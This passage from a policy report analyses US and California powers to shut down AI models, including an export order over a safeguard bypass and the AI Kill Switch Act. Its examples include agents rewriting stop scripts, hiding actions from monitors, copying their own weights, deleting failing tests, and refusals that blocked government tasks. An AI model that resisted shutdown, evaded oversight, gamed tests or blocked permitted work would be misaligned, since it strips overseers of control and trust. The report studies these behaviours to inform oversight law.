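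The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This was a better check than Indonesia or Malaysia announced before allowing Grok back, because a government laboratory examined the fix before the product returned. However, CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and nobody published a pass mark. If its researchers rated the old safeguards that highly, their opinion weakens the case for having taken Fable 5 offline.

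The repair was only part of the bargain. Lutnick's letter said the department had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security problems proactively, according to DW. Anthropic's own announcement lists broader commitments:

- give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
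- investigate significant bypasses quickly, tell the government about them and let it test the fixes;
- supply staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

These promises go well beyond fixing one flaw. They resemble the binding commitments that the EU's AI Office can accept from a developer, but no statute sets out how the US government would enforce them.

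The new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often and sends them to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that Fable 5 now refused basic questions about biology.

### No steps, no standard and no hearing

The order's main strength was speed. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter. California's DMV took almost a week to restrict Waymo, and an EU authority could need months to take a program like Hallam off the market. If Fable 5 had been giving strangers the full abilities of Mythos, waiting for a hearing would have been reckless. Gunningham and Sinclair make an exception to gradual escalation for this kind of danger.

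The power lets the government act quickly, but with almost no required procedure or published standards. One cabinet secretary made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and referred questions about that analysis to CAISI (S&P Global (2026)). His answer identified who assesses the risk, but he did not say how much risk would justify an order. Hoefer points out that the government already tests advanced models but has never published which results would lead to which restrictions.

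Anthropic also got no hearing before the order took effect and no written account of the evidence against it. When the DMV acts without warning, it must hold a hearing within 21 days if the company promptly asks for one. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what the criteria for restoring access were, and who would decide. Anthropic had no published answers, so it had to find out in negotiations what would satisfy the department.

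Export law also lacks intermediate measures suited to a chatbot. A better first response might have been to give Anthropic three days to block the reported technique, or to make Fable 5 send every cybersecurity question to an older model until the technique was blocked. Commerce could have come close to the second option by making it a condition of a licence. Instead, the order restricted access by nationality. Its terms would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but not a French nurse, even though nationality has little to do with whether someone will misuse a model.

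Anthropic has proposed a scale that could supply some of the missing steps. It would grade a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A regulator could attach a response to each grade, such as a repair deadline for a narrow flaw and immediate suspension for one that criminals are already using against a power grid. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so a government would need to check that the companies hadn't set the grades to serve their own interests.

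The order has probably made other developers more cautious. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the ultimate effect would be that companies "will not screw with the White House". Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that a regulator with only one drastic power could make a believable threat. Commerce has made its threat believable by carrying it out over a disputed flaw, but without a safety standard, developers still can't tell what would lead to another order.

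Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay saying the government should be able to block models that outside assessments found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. After the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power if a statute made the process fair and transparent. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards and procedure, and several bills are meant to do this.

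### The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" designation

The June order followed an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department had used Claude since 2024, and in late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, for which it said Claude wasn't reliable enough. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree.

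On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

A supply-chain designation restricts what the government and its suppliers buy. It can cost a company a lot of money, but it doesn't stop the public from using the company's models. People could still use Claude at home and at work after February, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public while the dispute was in court.

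The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, the government should have given it one beforehand | Yes, the department notified it promptly and then let it contest the decision |
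| Was this punishment for speech? | Yes, for criticising the government | No, the department excluded it for refusing an essential contract term |

The courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic can't access its models once they are inside a national security system, so it can't switch them off or alter them there. The restrictions in dispute were only contractual. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

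The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) put more weight on training. Anthropic builds some refusals into Claude before delivery, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation. The department therefore couldn't be sure that Claude would work when needed.

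Both descriptions can be true, since a developer with no remote access can still deliver a model that refuses an order. The harder legal issue is whether such a refusal falls under a statute that defines supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage, malicious functions and other manipulation. A customer that dislikes a product's known limits can buy another one, and the California judge agreed that the department was free to do so.

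The procurement law used for the second designation has more safeguards than the export order that cut off the public. Under section 4713, the head of the agency must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The agency must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, although it can postpone this in an emergency. The supplier then has 60 days to go directly to the appeals court. Commerce could send the June letter without showing that a milder measure would fail.

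The earlier dispute also made the June order look suspicious. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, while Sacks insisted that the two were unconnected. The California ruling found that the government had retaliated, but it covers only actions in February and March, so it doesn't settle what motivated the June order.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse expects the judges to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on 20 November, which left the Pentagon free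 to keep Claude out of its systems.

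## Proposed shutdown powers in the US Congress and California

No American statute is written specifically for stopping a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used export-control law when it wanted Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Several bills would create shutdown powers, but none has become law. One in Congress would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after a serious incident, and three others would let a new regulator block dangerous models. In California, a bill from December would give similar emergency powers to the state agency that handles earthquakes and wildfires.

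### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) deals only with how to stop an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give the homeland security secretary the power to stop a system, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks, power grids and other essential services.

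The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It covers companies that run the system or a product containing it, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

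These conditions leave out some developers that could be dangerous. A company that spent $5 billion on a model and used it only for its own research would have no customers, so the bill would not cover it. The bill would also not cover a startup whose first model became hugely popular in March, because the startup would have no revenue from the year before. An established developer's internal models would probably be covered, because a company that qualifies through its existing products would have to be able to shut down its other large systems. The secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, and could use those updates to cover the developers left out.

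Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each company to maintain the ability to:

- stop the system from producing any output;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The first two differ because cutting off access locks customers out but could leave the company's own copies running, in which case it would not help if the danger came from AI agents inside the company.

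#### The optional middle steps

The bill also describes a graduated response to evidence of a credible risk of an incident. A developer could slow the system down, limit the number of users or chips, switch off one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move customers to a backup or an earlier version. For example, if an agent that files insurance claims started probing its operator's network, the developer might cut it from 1,000 actions a minute to ten while engineers looked at the logs, and disable its internet access if the probing continued.

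The secretary would only have to consider requiring these steps, so a rule that required nothing between suspending an account and a full shutdown would satisfy the bill. CISA would have up to 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down safely, so developers might have to build their shutdown mechanisms three months before the guidance arrived.

### What counts as an incident

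The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds.

| Covered incident | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | An agent rewrites the script that should stop it |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage | A model that balances a power grid blacks out a city |
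| Hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent deletes the log of the messages it sent |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | A model gets hold of its own weights without permission |

Only the second kind requires someone to have been harmed. The secretary could therefore act on an early sign of trouble, whereas the capital triggers for American banks were often reached too late.

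The definition of loss of control is very broad, however. It gives serious examples, such as a model defying instructions at a power station, but sets no minimum level of danger. Read literally, it also covers the common case of a coding assistant that is told to fix a failing test and deletes it instead, because the system is pursuing a goal nobody intended. The main protection against an absurd order is that the secretary's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

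The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system under controlled conditions to find its faults, or during "other structured testing". If a model disabled its own shutdown script in 30 of 100 trial runs, the secretary could not issue an emergency order on that evidence. The exclusion makes sense because developers might stop running tests that could produce alarming results if those results could lead to an order against their product. But tests usually provide the earliest evidence of such behavior. Congress could require developers to report the results without making them grounds for an order.

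This exclusion makes it hard to say whether the bill would have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack grew out of a test of the models' hacking skills, so OpenAI could argue that it was part of a structured test. The better reading is that a test ends at the edge of the test environment, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. Adding a sentence to the bill that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects an outsider would make clear that such attacks are covered.

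The bill would probably not have supported the June order against Anthropic. That dispute was over a way for users to bypass a model's safeguards, and discovering such a flaw isn't a covered incident unless the model then does something on the bill's list.

### An emergency order, hour by hour

Merrow is a hypothetical AI agent that orders supplies for 300 hospitals and several thousand shops. It earns its developer $2 billion a year. In this scenario, the bill is in force. One Monday, a wholesaler's manager tells a group of Merrow agents to stop buying stock. The agents rewrite the stop script and keep buying.

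| Time | What happens | What the bill requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The agents ignore the instruction | This is a covered incident, though nobody is hurt |
| 11 a.m. | The developer confirms what happened | It has 15 days to report |
| Noon | It suspends the wholesaler's account | It must have the ability to do this |
| 1 p.m. | It phones CISA | It could have waited |
| 6 p.m. | The secretary orders it to stop Merrow buying anything without human approval | The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
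| 8 p.m. | The developer complies, saves the model's weights and activity data, tells customers and confirms that it has done so | As soon as practicable |
| Tuesday | CISA inspects the developer's systems | CISA must verify compliance, but has no deadline |
| Wednesday, 6 p.m. | Last moment to ask the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The next Monday, 6 p.m. | If the developer asked at the last moment, the answer is due | Five days; silence counts as a refusal |
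| Tuesday of the third week | The developer's incident report is due | 15 days after it became aware |
| Friday of the ninth week | Last day to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 60 days after the order |

In this example, the order comes nine hours after the agents ignore the instruction, and the developer carries it out two hours later. This happens so quickly only because the developer reports the problem by phone. If it had taken the full 15 days it was allowed, the secretary would have had to rely on a tip from the wholesaler or someone else to act sooner, and the agents could have done a great deal in that time.

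The requirement to save the weights is the opposite of the deletion orders that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used. Investigators need the model as evidence, and the developer needs it to restart the service. CISA must also check compliance itself, by audit, inspection or examination of the system's data, whereas the FTC mainly accepted sworn statements for the models in the Everalbum and Rite Aid cases.

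A company that disagrees with an order can ask the secretary, who issued it, to reconsider. The bill doesn't explicitly require the company to wait for an answer before going to court. The order stays in effect while the secretary reconsiders, unless the company persuades a court to suspend it.

The bill has no provision for ending an order. Even if Merrow's developer repaired the stop mechanism by Thursday, the secretary would have no deadline for examining the repair, no standard for approving it and no duty to lift the restriction. Congress could make an order expire after two weeks unless the secretary renewed it with new evidence, much as bank regulators must keep renewing a decision not to close a failing bank.

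#### The daily fines

After notice and a chance for a hearing, the secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. The secretary would have to consider how serious the breach was, whether the company had a record of violations and whether it had disclosed the breach itself.

The higher fine adds up to $7.3 billion over a year. That would ruin a company with the bill's minimum revenue of $500 million a year, but a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would still take in more than it paid. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, which would be a more serious threat to the largest developers.

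The bill's allowance for technical defects is a less obvious weakness. A company doesn't violate the law if a "technical defect" caused the breach and it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a late form, but it could also cover a shutdown mechanism that fails after the secretary orders Merrow's developer to shut the system down. The bill exists to prevent that failure, yet the failure is also a technical defect, so the developer could argue that it had 30 days to repair the mechanism without owing a penalty. Congress could avoid this by limiting the allowance to paperwork and other minor duties.

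### The other federal bills

Three broader bills would give the power to the Commerce Department. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bills share a structure in which a new regulator would run a testing system for advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | How it would control models | Status in early December 2026 |
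|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | In the House |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | No release of an advanced model without the regulator's approval | In the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies; a power to block models and to limit how fast their capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

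The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) is, as its title suggests, about the mildest step, reporting.

The MONITOR Act differs most from Lieu's bill in the effect of regulatory delay. Lieu's bill lets a model keep running until the secretary establishes that something has gone wrong, so a slow or timid regulator leaves the public exposed. Because the MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, delay holds back safe models along with dangerous ones.

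A licensing regime needs enough skilled staff to review models quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose developers submit 20 advanced models a year, each review takes 60 days, and each day of delay costs $2 million in lost benefits per model. The reviews cost 20 × 60 × $2 million = $2.4 billion a year. If one of the 20 models is dangerous and the tests have a 50% chance of catching it, licensing pays for itself only if that model would have done at least $4.8 billion of harm before an emergency order could stop it. Cutting the review to ten days lowers that threshold to $800 million.

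Licensing may be a smaller change than it sounds. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already operates. The administration has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If officials will decide which models are released anyway, a statute would at least give developers rules to hold them to.

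Approval before release does little about models that a developer uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The draft SAFE AI Act would do more, because evaluators inside the company could see a dangerous test before it began, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation from the developer without waiting for a regulator to act. But most of the measures would not start until 18 months after the bill passed.

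The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) would leave more to the regulator's judgment. Without binding standards, the regulator could adapt quickly to new dangers, but developers would find it harder to predict what might get a model blocked, which was also a complaint about the June order.

#### Prospects in Congress

Maloy, a Republican who represents Utah, is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) set out the plan on 19 November, and the draft followed about two weeks later.

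Bipartisan support in committee has not been enough so far. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Lieu, Trahan and Schiff would then have to reintroduce theirs.

### California's route from a veto to a shutdown power

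In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court to order one.

Jackson reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill, and that opponents attacked its "technically infeasible requirements". The California Assembly responded in an analysis that developers would have to shut down only models they controlled, and that downloaded open models would not contain a permanent kill switch. This answers the charge of infeasibility fairly well, but it also means that the bill could do nothing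 about copies on other people's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported.

#### Incident reports under SB 53

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish safety plans. The law doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it gives the state no power to order a shutdown.

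A developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether that attack, or any other incident of the past year, met the definition.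 Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from companies that chose to disclose them.

#### The 2026 order and the November report

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed, and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to report on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to the law:

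- placing independent evaluators inside the largest developers;
- having outsiders verify developers' safety plans and risk assessments;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, which an independent organisation would check on an ongoing basis;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include recent losses of control.

The third idea revived part of the bill that Newsom had rejected two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). It adds regular checks, because a shutdown mechanism that worked in January may not work in June, after the developer has moved the model to new data centres and given it the ability to edit its own software.

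The report, published on 18 November, went further than the order had asked. It recommends that the state set safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and law at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

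The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The worry is that each model could build a better one faster than people could check the result. Unlike a shutdown order, which stops an existing model, a cap would slow the development of its successor.

Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, as reported in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

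#### Two bills from December

Legislators introduced two bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a developer disclose information about one. The orders could include suspending a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

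AB 1 would also extend incident reporting to losses of control like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Merrow's developer would have to tell the state by Tuesday rather than by the third week. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and the largest would have to let in evaluators assigned by the state.

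AB 1 sets its threshold for the largest developers at $100 million a year in spending on frontier research and development. This is a better test than the revenue threshold in Lieu's bill, because a company can build a dangerous model long before it sells anything.

Cal OES works around the clock and is used to acting on incomplete information, such as when a fire is moving towards a town, but it has no comparable experience judging whether an AI model has escaped its developer's control. The evaluators inside companies could supply that knowledge if they report directly to the agency and don't depend on the developer's summaries.

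Court review matters more when the deciding agency is new to the field. Unless the final law sets a special procedure, a company would follow the ordinary one and ask a state court to set the order aside. Weeks without its main product could hurt the company more than losing the case, so it would be worth adding a guaranteed early hearing, like the one California's DMV must offer a suspended robotaxi company.

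The second bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, concerns the pace of development. Developers would have to publish every month how they divide their computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risk, and independent verifiers would check the figures. Cal OES could limit the share used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research.

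If a developer used 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for research, 35,000 for customers and 5,000 for safety work, Cal OES might cap research at 40,000 and require at least 10,000 for safety. Officials can count chips more easily than they can measure how capable a model is. However, the developer could relabel some research as safety work, since an experiment that makes a model follow instructions better might count as either. A cap also becomes less restrictive as software improves. If new training methods need half the computing power, 40,000 chips can do the work of 80,000, and the agency would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain its effect.

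California has unusual leverage because so many AI developers are there. Newsom's order says the state has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. Congress could remove that leverage. The draft Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI development, and it could conflict with California's new bills, according to Newsweek. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would all leave stronger state laws in place.

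### Objections to mandatory shutdown mechanisms

A mechanism that can turn off a widely used model is an obvious target. A criminal who gained control of it could demand a ransom, and a hostile government could use it to disrupt thousands of businesses at once.

Most of this danger exists without these bills, because developers that host their own models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Lieu's bill would not let the government turn models off directly. The secretary would send an order for the company's staff to carry out, so an attacker who broke into CISA would still need to deceive or break into the company. But a forged order could do a lot of damage, so developers would need a reliable way to check that an order was genuine before obeying it.

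A rough comparison shows when a shutdown mechanism is worth having:

chance of needing it × harm × share of the harm it prevents > chance of misuse × cost of the outage.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a model causes $20 billion of harm, and that a working shutdown mechanism would prevent half of it. The mechanism would then prevent an expected $100 million of harm a year. If there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that an attacker triggers it, and the outage would cost $500 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. The cost of an outage will rise as more of the economy comes to depend on a few models, and at $5 billion, the expected loss would equal the benefit.

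#### Services that depend on the model

The second objection is mainly about the harm an outage could cause. If Merrow orders drugs for 300 hospitals, a shutdown meant to protect people could leave patients without medicine. Officials who know this may hesitate to use the power at all.

Lieu's bill partly addresses this by requiring the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving a service to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version helps only if it doesn't have the same fault, so hospitals would also need a way to order drugs without Merrow.

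A stronger rule would require regular rehearsals. Twice a year, for example, the developer could switch Merrow off for an hour at an agreed time, and each hospital would have to keep working. Rehearsals would be a nuisance, but they would show, before an emergency, which customers had no backup and whether the shutdown mechanism worked. Lieu's bill doesn't require developers to hold rehearsals or customers to keep working through them.

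#### Officials who abuse the power

The hardest objection to answer is that officials may use a shutdown power against companies they dislike. This fear has a factual basis, because a court in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to Techdirt.

Lieu's bill has some protection against politically motivated orders. The secretary must identify a specific incident, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress, and the company can go to court. But the president can fire the secretary at will, the definition of loss of control is broad enough to fit almost any model, and an order has no expiry date. Nonpublic information that companies submit is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests. That protects trade secrets and details useful to hackers, but makes a political decision harder for outsiders to spot.

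A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would raise the same worry more often, because every advanced model would need approval. An official could punish a company just by delaying a decision. Fixed deadlines for each review and written reasons for every refusal would help.

Supporters of the California bills reply that the alternative is to trust the companies. Bauer-Kahan argues that public accountability can't depend on a company's willingness to share information. The industry is less united against regulation than it was in 2024. Newsweek reports that Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and for graduated safeguards on AI that does AI research. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says governments will need to define the "safe frontier" in law in 2027.

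The reply argues persuasively for a power to stop AI systems, but it doesn't settle how much discretion officials should have in using it. Officials could act even if no statute passed, since the Commerce Department shut down two models without one. A narrow list of incidents, an early hearing before someone independent and an expiry date would make abuse harder, and an order could still take effect on the first day.
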